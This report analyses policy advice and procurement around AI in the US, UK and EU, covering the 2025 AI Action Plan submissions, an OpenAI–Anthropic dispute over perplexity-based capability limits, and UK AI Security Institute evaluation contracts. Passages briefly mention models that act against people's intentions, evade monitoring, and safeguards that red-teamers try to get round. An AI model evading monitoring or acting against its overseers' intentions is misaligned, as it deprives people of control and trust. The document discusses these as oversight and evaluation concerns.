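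The logarithmic score can make the penalty larger. It depends on the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so it penalizes confident mistakes severely. Under this rule, the expected loss from shading is about as large in the rare case as in the ordinary one. But the whole penalty arrives in the year of the disaster, when people may have more urgent concerns than the advisor's reputation. Reputation can keep an advisor honest only if the truth comes out often enough, and changing the scoring formula doesn't make it come out sooner.

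Forecasters can instead look for earlier events that would show whose view of the danger is better. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 superforecasters and experts partly to find such "crux" questions. A separate study it published in July 2025 shows how earlier events can test forecasts. The 46 biosecurity experts and 22 leading forecasters in that study judged that recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. Nobody can check that judgement yet, but most of the experts had also said that AI would not cross one critical threshold of ability until 2030, and it had already done so in early 2025.

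## AI companies and think tanks advising the US government, 2025–2026

Much of the advice the US government receives on AI is unpaid, and nobody scores it afterwards. The government collected a great deal of it in early 2025, after President Trump ordered an AI Action Plan on 23 January. On 6 February, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what the plan should contain, and the comment period closed on 15 March. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, published the comments on 24 April and counts 10,068 of them (*Comments Received in Response to*, 2025). The plan came out on 23 July.

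One official spending five minutes on each response would have needed 839 hours, or about 21 working weeks. The plan appeared less than 19 weeks after the deadline. Several people could have shared the reading, but a little-known group was less likely than a well-known company to have its response read carefully.

The government also made its opinion plain in the request, seeking actions that would "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and spare companies unnecessarily burdensome requirements. Respondents therefore knew what the government wanted to hear, which is the condition for pandering. But the government published the responses, so rivals could read and criticise them.

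### What the companies and think tanks asked for

Lehane (2025), the vice president who signed OpenAI's submission, proposed protecting companies from state laws on the security of the most advanced ("frontier") models if they voluntarily let federal experts test their models. Lehane counted 781 state AI bills that year and acknowledged that only Congress could override state law.

Anthropic (2025) wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute and build up its own tests for national security risks. Anthropic also said that developers, including itself, should have to test their systems if evidence showed critical risks. Google, in its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), favoured voluntary evaluations and wanted other countries to accept tests that a company had done with its home government.

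The table compares these requests with the plan, as reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The "diffusion rule" was a Biden administration regulation that sorted countries into three tiers for exports of advanced chips. The H20 is a chip Nvidia designed for sale in China. "Fair use" is the American doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's permission.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | July 2025 plan |
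|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Voluntary, in return for legal protection | Keep the institute; require tests if the evidence warrants it | Voluntary, with results accepted abroad | The renamed institute tests models in partnership with developers |
| Export controls | Keep the diffusion rule, with more countries in the top tier | Restrict the H20; review more chip orders | Reduce the burden on US cloud companies | Stronger enforcement, chip location checks and new controls on chipmaking parts |
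| State AI laws | Override those on frontier model security | Not a priority | Override those affecting frontier models | Limit AI funding to states with burdensome rules |
| Copyright | Protect AI training as fair use | Not a priority | Protect AI training as fair use | No provision |

Each company's position on chip restrictions suited its business. Google rents computing power around the world and complained about the costs the restrictions imposed on American cloud providers. OpenAI wanted as many countries as possible to build on American AI, and described those countries in terms of market share. Anthropic doesn't sell chips, and the restrictions hold back its Chinese competitors.

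Because these interests differed, officials received arguments they could compare and check. Anthropic explained that the H20 is poor at initial training but very good at generating text, which newer training methods need in large amounts. It also pointed out a gap that Google had less reason to mention: buyers in middle-tier countries could order up to 1,700 advanced chips, worth about $40 million, without review.

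The companies' interests were more closely aligned on other subjects. OpenAI and Google both asked for protection from state laws and for favourable copyright rules, so others had to make the case against these requests. Publishers were among those who did so on copyright, and Just Security lists their trade body, the News/Media Alliance, among the respondents.

The non-profits had different priorities. Stanford HAI (2025), writing with two other Stanford centres, put open innovation first and asked for evidence-based rules that would protect Americans without stifling innovation. The Center for Democracy & Technology, which wrote *CDT Comments on AI Action Plan* (2025), defends civil liberties online, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) campaigns for AI safeguards. Both groups opposed the companies' position on state laws later that spring, when Congress considered a ten-year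 moratorium on state regulation of AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. *Trump's Plan for AI*, by the Georgetown University think tank CSET, treats the plan's funding provision as a similar effort by the executive branch to limit state regulation.

Some companies proposed changes that would have helped them win federal contracts. OpenAI suggested faster security approval for federal AI suppliers that met criteria such as being incorporated in the United States and having a model in the top 20 of a recognised ranking. Google urged agencies to use several suppliers and rely less on "legacy vendors". Either change might also have served the government well.

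### Agreement with the plan is weak evidence of influence

Anthropic welcomed the AI Action Plan and wrote in *Thoughts on America’s AI Action Plan* that many of the recommendations "reflect" its submission. OpenAI (2025) was pleased that the plan recognised the importance of chips, data, talent and energy. Researchers concerned with AI risk also praised parts of the plan. LawAI, a legal research institute, praised its support for evaluations and for interpretability, the study of how AI models arrive at their outputs. Staff at IAPS, a think tank that works on AI security, praised its measures on incident response and military AI.

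A plan this broad will overlap with almost any long submission. A match is stronger evidence of influence when the government was less likely to adopt the idea anyway. Suppose an item had a 70% chance of appearing without a particular company's advice. Its appearance can then multiply the odds that the advice was decisive by at most 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4. For an item with only a 5% chance, the limit is 20. Faster permits for data centres were surely an item of the first kind, since the administration had made energy a priority from its first day.

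Even an unusual match between a submission and the plan can have several possible sources. The plan proposed checking the location of advanced chips to catch smuggling. OpenAI had recommended developing security features in the chips, but the Center for a New American Security, another respondent, had published a study of such features in January 2024. OpenAI, Google and the Center for Democracy & Technology each stated in their submissions that the government could reuse the text without attribution, so officials could have copied a passage without recording its origin.

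The administration did not grant several of the companies' requests, so they did not simply write the plan. In May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule, which OpenAI had wanted to amend and Anthropic had wanted to tighten. Shortly before the plan appeared, it reversed its restrictions on the H20 chip over Anthropic's objections. Anthropic also regretted that the plan did so little to make developers report publicly on their safety testing. The plan left out copyright, but AI companies still had President Trump's support on the issue. He said in a speech the same day that they could not be expected to pay for every article or book their models learned from.

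### New wording and new recommendations

The companies tailored their submissions to the Trump administration. OpenAI's opened with a quotation from President Trump's executive order and referred to the Chinese Communist Party more than ten times. It used the word "safety" three times, once in the name of the AI Safety Institute. Google quoted Vice President Vance and complained that policymakers had long paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". Anthropic presented its testing proposals as a way to enhance national security.

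Of the organisations that also advised the government under President Biden, Google changed its advice the least. In 2023 it told the Commerce Department that existing regulators should oversee AI in their own sectors, with NIST as a central source of expertise. In 2025 it still wanted rules for each sector and a leading role for NIST.

Anthropic had made its security argument well before the change of government. In July 2023 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned a Senate committee that AI might soon help people make biological weapons. He asked for tighter control of the chip supply, more money for NIST and compulsory testing of powerful models. Anthropic's 2025 submission made similar versions of the first two requests but weakened the third, proposing compulsory tests only if the government first found evidence of critical risks.

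OpenAI's position changed the most. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked senators to create an agency that would license the most capable models. In August 2024 the company opposed California's SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on the largest developers, so its retreat from regulation began under President Biden. By March 2025 it wanted a partnership that was "purely voluntary and optional". OpenAI may have gone further to please the new administration, but it could also have been responding to its commercial interests or to the release in January 2025 of R1, a strong model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

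Stanford's researchers also continued to support open models but changed their argument. In 2024 they weighed the models' benefits against the added risk of misuse. In 2025 the Stanford centres called openness a strategic advantage for American competitiveness. Both arguments may be sound, and choosing the one that matters to the client is ordinary persuasion.

Framing AI advice around security becomes a problem when it makes the advice incomplete. A government that hears about AI only as a security matter may not ask about discrimination, or about accidents that involve no enemy. America's AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. CSET pointed out that the guide doesn't specifically mention misinformation. This correction was easy to make and useful to the government, but it came after the plan was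 public.

### What studies of corporate influence can establish

A consultation shows only the advice that organisations are willing to publish. In 2024 Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 experts about how AI companies influence American policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (shaping the questions that officials think about), thirteen direct advocacy, ten influence over academics, and nine the control of information. The experts worried most that companies would secure weak rules, no rules, or rules that emphasised some goals at the expense of others.

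The interviews record what informed people believed before the change of administration, not how often companies succeeded. The consultation does not fully fit the experts' account, because the White House set the agenda in its request and the companies adapted to it. The companies may still have influenced the request beforehand, in meetings that left no public record.

OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000, according to disclosures compiled by the research group OpenSecrets. Since then, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes most state regulation of AI. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. None of these figures shows that the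 money changed a decision, but officials can no longer assume that two AI companies advising them want the same thing.

### Who pays the think tanks

Most think tanks that advise on AI depend on technology companies, on philanthropists worried about AI risk, or on both. The Center for Democracy & Technology publishes its list of donors, which has included Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. CSET began in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which is one of the largest funders of research on catastrophic risks from AI. The foundation's main funders are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

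The Center for a New American Security has taken money from both Open Philanthropy and technology companies. When questioned about its independence, it usually replies that it has more than 100 funders and keeps sole editorial control of its work. Having many donors makes it less dependent on any one of them, but this protects its independence less if several donors want the same policy.

The two kinds of money also overlap. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, so critics could argue that a foundation funding advice on AI safety stood to gain from rules that favoured the company. Moskovitz later moved the investment into a non-profit vehicle, which answers the charge of personal profit, but the foundation and Anthropic could still share mistaken beliefs about risk.

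Funding is a reason to check a think tank's work, but not evidence that the work is wrong. Donors usually choose organisations that already agree with them. To show that a grant changed an organisation's advice, a researcher would have to compare its recommendations before and after the grant with those of similar organisations that didn't receive the grant over the same period.

### OpenAI and Anthropic argue over a speed limit

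In late 2026, competition between the same companies produced a more useful exchange. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies should adopt a common measure of progress, and published OpenAI's figures. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal would require companies to have safeguards in place before each step up.

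The suggested measure, perplexity, describes how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first stage of its training, a model learns to assign probabilities to the next word in a passage (strictly, to the next word or piece of a word). Its performance is usually given as a "loss":

loss = the average of −ln(probability given to the word that came next)

perplexity = e^loss

This is the logarithmic score that forecasters use, applied to words. Better models have lower perplexity. If a model gave the correct words in a three-word passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its loss would be 1.39 and its perplexity 4, so its average uncertainty would be the same as in a choice among four equally likely words.

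Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that the measure has remained informative while many tests of AI ability have become obsolete. A commentator quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, preferred it to a limit on computing power because companies keep finding ways to get more out of the same computers.

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures, called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, but raised three objections to using it as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets out these objections.

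First, loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

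Kaplan's second objection is that companies could game the measure. They could stay under the limit by changing training in ways that make a model's loss look worse without weakening the finished model. The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

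The first objection is well supported, but it counts against a limit based on loss alone, and Kaplan himself says Pachocki had proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements". A limit on loss might still slow progress. In an outside analysis, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that ability among open-weight models with equal perplexity rose about 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. At that rate, two years of progress would take nearly four under a cap. Ivanov doubts that the result would carry over to the leading companies, which under a cap would put more effort into the other stages of training.

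Both companies had something to gain. OpenAI can slow down more safely if its competitors do too, and a limit on pretraining would leave it free to improve its models through reinforcement learning. It could also benefit from being credited with restraint. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* remarked that Pachocki's call for caution read oddly coming from the company releasing models fastest. Anthropic had a reason to find fault because it competes with OpenAI, and its chief executive had his own plan for slowing AI development, which Kaplan's measures were meant to complement.

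But each company also published something that could hurt it. Pachocki admitted that the figures gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, and Kaplan acknowledged faults in Anthropic's training. Statements that could hurt the speaker deserve more trust than praise for a government's plan.

The exchange also improved the proposal within two weeks. Kaplan suggested that companies also track how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. An official with no technical staff could now see the main weakness of a limit on loss and some ways to address it. In the consultation, by contrast, respondents submitted their advice separately and had no formal round in which to answer each other.

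Officials would still have to accept much of the evidence without checking it. Checking a company's loss figures requires access to the version of the model from before reinforcement learning, and the leading companies rarely give outsiders that access. OpenAI has called for more funding for the government's testing centre, but a larger budget would not by itself give the centre access to that version.

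## How the UK AI Security Institute buys outside evaluations

The British government can check some of what AI companies tell it because the AI Security Institute tests their models. The institute has evaluated more than 30 leading models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It pays outside suppliers to help by writing evaluations, recruiting people for studies and reviewing its methods.

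The AI Security Institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, signs the contracts for outside evaluations and publishes notices of them on two government websites, Find a Tender and Contracts Finder. Many of the contracts go through RM6200, a government purchasing list for AI. Suppliers apply to join the list, and the department can then hold a call-off competition, in which only those on the list may bid.

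The label on a procurement notice does not always show whether suppliers competed for the contract. Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records 18 bids for one contract but classes it as an award "without prior publication of a call for competition". Both entries can be right, because a call-off, which is a purchase from a list of pre-approved suppliers, needs no public advertisement. Contracts Finder (2024) lists a contract with Faculty AI as a call-off, but the website uses that label both for competitions among listed suppliers and for direct purchases from one of them.

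The table covers eleven contracts for the institute. A direct award is a contract the department gives to one supplier without inviting competing bids.

| Supplier and award date | Task | Value | Procedure | Bids | Criteria listed | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse, Jan 2024 | Biology evaluations of models that can use tools | £235,084 | Direct award | 1 | Price | Find a Tender |
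| Pattern Labs, Jan 2024 | Cyber evaluation and analysis of safeguards | £195,434, later £293,151 | Direct award | Not given | Not given | Contracts Finder |
| Gryphon Scientific, Jan 2024 | Analysis and research | £267,618 | Direct award | 1 | Price | Find a Tender |
| Turing Innovations, Mar 2024 | Attempts by human experts to defeat a model's safeguards | £160,750 | Direct award | 1 | Price | Find a Tender |
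| Deloitte, July 2024 | Automated tests of chemistry and biology skills | £400,000 | Call-off | 4 | Price | Find a Tender |
| Faculty, Oct 2024 | Map of models' safeguards and weak points | £298,630 | Call-off | Not given | Not given | Contracts Finder |
| Smarter Society, Oct 2024 | Running a fund for evaluations | £2.3 million | Call-off | Not given | Not given | Contracts Finder |
| Rethink Priorities, July 2025 | Research and evaluations on cyber and autonomous skills | £5 million | Call-off | 18 | Quality 70%, price 20%, social value 10% | Find a Tender |
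| Prolific, Aug 2025 | Participants for human studies | £5 million | Call-off | 2 | Price | Find a Tender |
| SaferAI, Oct 2025 | Review of the institute's risk assessment methods | £63,543 | Direct award | 1 | Technical 100, price 100 | Find a Tender |
| RAND Europe, Dec 2025 | Ways to monitor AI risks in critical infrastructure | £348,959 | Call-off | Not given | Not given | Contracts Finder |

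These are not all of the institute's contracts, but they suggest that direct awards account for little of the money. The five direct awards in the table total about £1.0 million, compared with £13.3 million for the six call-offs. The institute made four of the five direct awards in its first five months, when it had to find suppliers quickly.

The criteria column is not fully reliable. Three of the direct awards list price as the only criterion, although there was no second price to compare. Officials may enter price by default when they fill in the form, so the entry does not prove that Deloitte or Prolific won by being cheapest. SaferAI's notice lists technical merit and price at 100 points each, so these figures cannot be percentages of one total.

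### Eighteen bids for one contract

Rethink Priorities, a non-profit research group, won the best-documented competition. The institute wanted a partner to research and test what advanced models can do in cyber attacks and when acting on their own. Small or medium-sized organisations submitted 13 of the 18 bids. The department signed the contract with the British arm of Rethink Priorities on 1 July 2025.

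Quality counted for 70% of the score, price for 20% and social value for 10%. Social value means the wider social, economic and environmental benefits of how a supplier does the work, not the accuracy of its evaluations.

The department did not publish the bidders' scores or its formula for turning prices into points. A common formula gives the cheapest bid 100 points and every other bid the lowest price divided by its own price, times 100. The total is then:

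0.7 × quality + 0.2 × price score + 0.1 × social value

With invented figures for two bidders, the result could look like this:

| | Quality | Price offered | Price score | Social value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder A | 84 | £2.5 million | 70 | 60 | 78.8 |
| Bidder B | 76 | £1.75 million | 100 | 60 | 79.2 |

Bidder B wins by 0.4 points despite having the weaker proposal, because its price is 30% lower, which counts for as much as 8.6 points of quality. Bidder A would have won with one more point for quality or five more for social value.

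A third bidder could change the result even with no chance of winning. Suppose C offers to do the work for £1 million and gets 40 for quality and 60 for social value. The formula now compares A's and B's prices with C's, so A's price score falls to 40 and B's to 57. A wins with 72.8 points to B's 70.6, and C comes last with 54, though it would have won on price alone.

A heavy weight on quality makes it harder for a supplier to win by offering cheap, careless work. But the assessors score proposals before the evaluations exist, and with many bidders, the winner is likely to be one whose proposal they overrated. If all 18 bidders were equally good and the scores contained random errors that followed a bell curve, the top score would overstate the winner's quality by about 1.8 standard deviations on average. With a standard deviation of five points, the winner would look about nine points better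 than it was.

The institute had already ordered private capture-the-flag evaluations from Rethink Priorities, in an order dated 19 September 2024 (Contracts Finder, 2024). Officials could have compared what it promised then with what it delivered, as well as reading its new proposal. An existing supplier also knows what the client likes, which helps it write a winning bid even if its work is no better than a newcomer's. The institute values such familiarity. In a notice for a different contract, reproduced in Stotles' *AISI Analysis Call-off Contract (Full Service)*, it asked for work "at pace" from a supplier who already knew the institute's work.

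The notice for the 2025 contract gives an initial estimate of £2.5 million and a total of £5 million, but does not explain the difference. The department may have doubled the budget after seeing the bids, or left room to order more work later. Neither figure shows how much the department has paid.

### Direct awards and "technical reasons"

Procurement rules let a department skip competition when only one supplier can do the work. Find a Tender (2024) justifies the choice of FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, by saying that competition "is absent for technical reasons" and that only FutureHouse can supply the services. *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI's AI Safety Programmes* (Find Tender, 2024) and *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* (Find Tender, 2024) give the same reason, almost word for word, for Gryphon Scientific and Turing Innovations.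 None of the three notices identifies the technical reason. Contracts Finder (2024) gives no reason for choosing Pattern Labs, the security company now called Irregular.

The claim may well have been true. Few organisations in early 2024 had written tests of whether a language model could use laboratory software, and an institute that had just opened could not easily wait for a new supplier to learn how. By July 2024, however, four suppliers were bidding to write chemistry and biology tests, according to Find Tender's *AI Safety Institute* (2024). A year later, 18 wanted the cyber and autonomy contract. The tasks were not identical, and the market had grown, partly because of the institute's own efforts. The notice behind *AI Strategic Business Partner* describes an aim to "stimulate the wider safety research marketplace". A technical reason that was sound in January 2024 could therefore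 have stopped being valid by the next contract.

The department also increased the value of two of the direct awards after making them. It raised Pattern Labs' contract by exactly half within three months. Turing Innovations' contract started below the threshold for publication on Find a Tender and later rose above it. Extending a contract is a quick way to get more work from a supplier who is doing well, but it gives rivals no chance to offer something better.

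The department explained one direct award more fully. In 2025 it awarded £720,000 to Mila, a Canadian research institute, to deliver the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence on AI risks. According to Find Tender's *International Resource* (2025), Mila had already delivered two editions, and the AI Security Institute needed an organisation able to recruit, employ and pay the specialists who would write the next one. Officials published this explanation on 23 April. Find a Tender lists the award decision on 19 May and a pause until 29 May before the contract could be signed, so rivals had five weeks to object. By contrast, the department published the notices for FutureHouse, Gryphon Scientific and SaferAI on the day it concluded each contract.

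Without competition, a supplier has less reason to overpromise or rush its bid. But if it wants the next contract, it has the same reason as any other supplier to please the institute, and no competitor has examined its proposal.

### Paying for a review of the institute's own methods

In October 2025 the department paid SaferAI to review the institute's risk assessment methods. SaferAI is a French non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, and it also works for the European Commission. Find a Tender (2025) lists the price as £63,542.92 and gives "absence of competition for technical reasons" as the reason for the direct award.

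An outside reviewer can find faults that the staff who designed a method are badly placed to notice. These include routes to harm that the institute has overlooked, assumptions that newer models have made obsolete, and single estimates where a range would better reflect the uncertainty.

The notice's one-line description of the work mentions no repeat tests, so SaferAI's review of methods, unlike a backcheck, probably could not have revealed that a tester had recorded a result wrongly or stopped too soon. At an assumed rate of £1,000 a day, the fee would pay for about 64 days of one person's work, which is enough to read the methods closely but not to repeat a large trial.

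The institute was both the client and the subject of the review, like the factories in Gujarat that hired their own pollution auditors. Its incentives are better, because it uses its own assessments and benefits from finding errors in them, whereas the factories mostly needed a clean report to show the regulator. But a critical review could still embarrass the institute, and SaferAI may hope for more work from it. A reviewer chosen by somebody else, such as a parliamentary committee, would have less reason to be lenient. Publishing the review with the institute's reply would let other specialists judge whether SaferAI had missed anything.

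### A fund for buying many evaluations

Arranging a separate contract for each test takes up a lot of officials' time. In October 2024 the department hired a small London company, Smarter Society, to run a fund for evaluations. According to Contracts Finder (2025), the aim was to "massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite" and the contract was worth £2.3 million. Contracts Finder does not show how that money was split between the people who wrote the tests and Smarter Society for running the fund.

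The advantage of buying from many authors is that they are less likely to share the same blind spots than one large supplier's staff. But if the fund pays authors for each test it accepts, they earn the most by writing many tests quickly, unless somebody rejects the poor ones. The notice gives no rules for payment or acceptance, and does not make clear whether Smarter Society or the institute chose the tests.

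The contract ran for a little over five months. Like Faculty's, it ended on 31 March 2025, the last day of the government's financial year, so the budget may have set the deadline. The department published the notice on 9 October 2025, nearly a year after the award and six months after the work was due to end, which was too late for outsiders to influence how the fund spent its money.

The institute also gives grants through its Challenge Fund, which offers researchers between £50,000 and £200,000 per project (Contracts Finder, 2025). The institute publishes its priority topics, but applicants may propose others (Stotles, *AISI Challenge Fund Grant*). Researchers can therefore get funding for questions the institute had not considered, which contractors working to a specification can seldom do. However, the institute cannot rely on grants to provide a particular test by a particular date.

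### Suppliers that also work for AI companies

The institute contracted Faculty to map the safeguards of "selected closed-source advanced AI systems" and the ways an attacker might get round them. The contract notice does not name the systems. Tech.eu's *UK AI firm Faculty to be acquired by consulting giant Accenture* (2026) reports that Faculty checks models for safety before release for clients including OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies make leading closed models, so Faculty may have examined its own clients' models for the government.

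Faculty could understate a customer's weak points, or a customer could learn from Faculty how the institute looks for them. Faculty's experience with customers is also useful to the institute, because a firm that has tested a model for its developer knows where to look. No public evidence shows that Faculty favoured a customer.

The connection has since become closer. TechIntelPro's *Accenture Acquires Faculty, Names Dr. Marc Warner CTO* (2026) reports that the consultancy Accenture completed its purchase of Faculty in March 2026. Anthropic has announced that it and Accenture will jointly invest in a centre to design products using Anthropic's Claude models. The purchase cannot have affected the safeguards contract, which was due to end a year earlier, but it matters for any later contract because Faculty's parent company now stands to gain if Claude sells well.

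The government's answers about Faculty deal mainly with whether ministers were involved. In March 2025 an MP asked for a copy and the value of a Faculty contract from November 2024, the month the safeguards work began. In a reply republished in Parallel Parliament's *Faculty* (2025), the minister Feryal Clark wrote that officials had run the procurement under Cabinet Office rules without involving ministers, and described a contract that began in February 2024 and was worth £2,344,378. Neither the date nor the value matches the safeguards contract. Parallel Parliament also shows that Clark gave the same reply when asked whether the Secretary of State had stood aside from decisions about Faculty. A question from the week before, on the same website, concerned Faculty's "monitoring software", so the larger contract may have had nothing to do with evaluations.

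Faculty's public reply came from Andrew van der Lem, the head of its defence team, in Coulter (2025), *Faculty AI’s defence chief on the promise and perils of military tech*. Asked about press criticism of the firm's military work and its ties to the government, he said that many people had "treated it as an advert". Neither reply addresses whether a firm should assess a company's models for the government while the company is also paying it to assess them.

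### What the contracts require

The department has published the contract with RAND Europe, a research institute, with names and prices blacked out (Contracts Finder, 2025). RAND Europe's task was to map how critical services such as energy and water use AI and to design ways of monitoring the risks. The contract is for research, not model testing, but it shows what the AI Security Institute asks of a supplier.

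The institute owns everything RAND Europe produces and makes the final decision on "whether and how to publish". RAND Europe must prepare both a complete version of each report and a version for publication. This arrangement protects information that should stay private, such as a full account of how to disrupt a water company. It also means that a supplier whose conclusions embarrass the institute would need its agreement to publish them. Another order from the same purchasing list, also on Contracts Finder, gives the institute ownership of the intellectual property too.

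Several contract terms support the accuracy of RAND Europe's work. RAND Europe must arrange independent checks of everything it delivers, for example by an outside academic, and give the institute all the data behind its findings. However, RAND Europe chooses the checker, so the check is weaker than if the institute chose.

Other terms reward speed and agreement. RAND Europe's performance is measured by whether it answers queries within two working days, communicates openly and meets milestones, and delivery on time is "of the essence". The specification lists short timelines as a key risk. RAND Europe had five weeks, from 5 January to 9 February 2026, to produce a map covering every sector of critical infrastructure. Any haste would come from the client's timetable rather than a race between suppliers, although a bidder who asked for more time might have lost to one who did not.

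The institute also sends detailed comments on drafts and won't pay extra for long rounds of redrafting. The contract therefore makes it "essential" for RAND Europe to talk to officials while writing, so that the final documents will be "acceptable". Most clients want this kind of consultation, and it can prevent a useless report, but it also gives the supplier a financial reason to find out early what officials would like to read. A clause protecting findings the institute dislikes would reduce the risk that the supplier shapes its findings to please officials, but the published order has none.

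The order also has no conflict-of-interest clause of its own. It incorporates the standard terms of the purchasing list, so any duty to avoid or declare a conflict would have to come from those. General terms can cover a consultant with a family connection to an official, but they are unlikely to settle whether a supplier may test a model made by one of its own customers.

Price seems to have mattered little. The specification set a maximum of £350,000, and Contracts Finder (2026) records a contract worth £348,959. When bidders know the budget, they have good reason to spend all of it and compete on the work they promise.

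### Awards in 2026 and what remains unknown

The department signed a much larger contract on 21 January 2026, a £10.5 million direct award to the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement laboratory. Find Tender's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) describes a four-year programme to help create better tools for testing AI systems. The centre is separate from the institute, but its tools could improve the work of the institute's suppliers. Unlike the notices for the institute's earlier direct awards, this one records that officials prepared a conflicts of interest assessment. The contract's performance targets are at least three research outputs a year and at least three joint projects or industry events in total, which the laboratory could meet even if its tools measured nothing useful.

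In June 2026 the department gave Avella Security a short-term contract to continue specialist security and programme support at the institute. Find Tender's *DSIT Continuation of Security Support Services* (2026) cites a need for "immediate continuity of delivery". This need favours existing suppliers in any field where a pause would be harmful. Several have been with the institute from the start. The list of early partners in techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* includes Faculty, Gryphon Scientific and RAND.

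No published audit appears to cover the institute's purchases. The National Audit Office's *Cross-government* page lists a study of innovation in government procurement for spring 2027, which may or may not include them. Members of Parliament concerned about conflicts of interest around AI have focused mostly on individuals. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, for example, objected when a former AI adviser to the prime minister took a role with Anthropic while chairing a public research funder.

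The most important omission from the public record is the quality of the delivered work. The notices show who won and sometimes how many lost, but not what the losers proposed, how many tests the institute accepted, how many it had to repair, or whether a supplier's finding ever changed a decision. The institute says in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had mainly shared its results within government and with AI companies, so outsiders can rarely trace a published result to the supplier who wrote the test.

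The institute could check the quality of the evaluations it buys more easily than most clients could. It can rerun a supplier's test on the same model, or give two suppliers the same small task and compare their answers. If it published how often such checks found serious faults, without naming the suppliers if necessary, others could begin to see whether the contract that drew 18 bids produced better evaluations than those that drew only one.

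## Consultants and evaluators hired by the European Commission

The European Commission has powers over AI companies that the UK institute lacks. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, the Commission can evaluate a company's model and then ask the company to reduce a risk or restrict the model's availability. The Act came into force in August 2024, and a year later its rules began to apply to general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and power products such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

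The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, hired consultants to support the drafting of a code of practice for developers, and later hired evaluators to help it judge how dangerous particular models were.

### Consultants for the code of practice

The code sets out how developers can comply with the Act. Signing it is voluntary, but its wording still mattered. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, writes in *Coded for Privileged Access* that negotiators weakened most of the binding duties on general-purpose models during a 36-hour session in December 2023 and left important safeguards to the code.

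In September 2024 the Commission appointed thirteen experts to draft the code, and about 1,000 participants contributed through plenary sessions and workshops. The AI Office also wanted outside help with the drafting. Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the office gave the contract to the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels.

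The thirteen experts were responsible for the text, so the contractors' influence depended on what they did for those experts. Arranging meetings gives a consultant very little influence, but a consultant who summarizes hundreds of comments can leave out an objection without anyone noticing. Outsiders could not easily tell which kind of work Wavestone and Intellera did, and one person used AsktheEU, a website for requesting EU documents, to ask the AI Office for papers describing the two firms' tasks.

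### The complaint about commercial ties

Corporate Europe Observatory and a German campaign group, LobbyControl, announced that they would complain to the European Ombudsman on 4 June 2025. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, investigates complaints about how EU institutions behave. The groups argued that Wavestone and Intellera both had a direct commercial interest in the rules for general-purpose AI.

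Wavestone said in 2023 that it would work with Microsoft to introduce its AI assistant, Copilot, in French companies. It won a "Microsoft Partner of the Year" award in 2024, the year the drafting began. Intellera is part of the Accenture group, a consultancy that earns substantial revenue from generative AI services and later bought the British evaluator Faculty. Kroet reported no similar allegation against CEPS.

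The Commission's tender had ruled out conflicting interests "which may negatively affect the contract performance". The two groups read this strictly and said the Commission should reject any consultancy with a vested commercial interest. The clause is less strict than that, because the Commission has to decide whether a particular interest might harm the work. A large consultancy has so many clients that it will nearly always have some interest in a new law.

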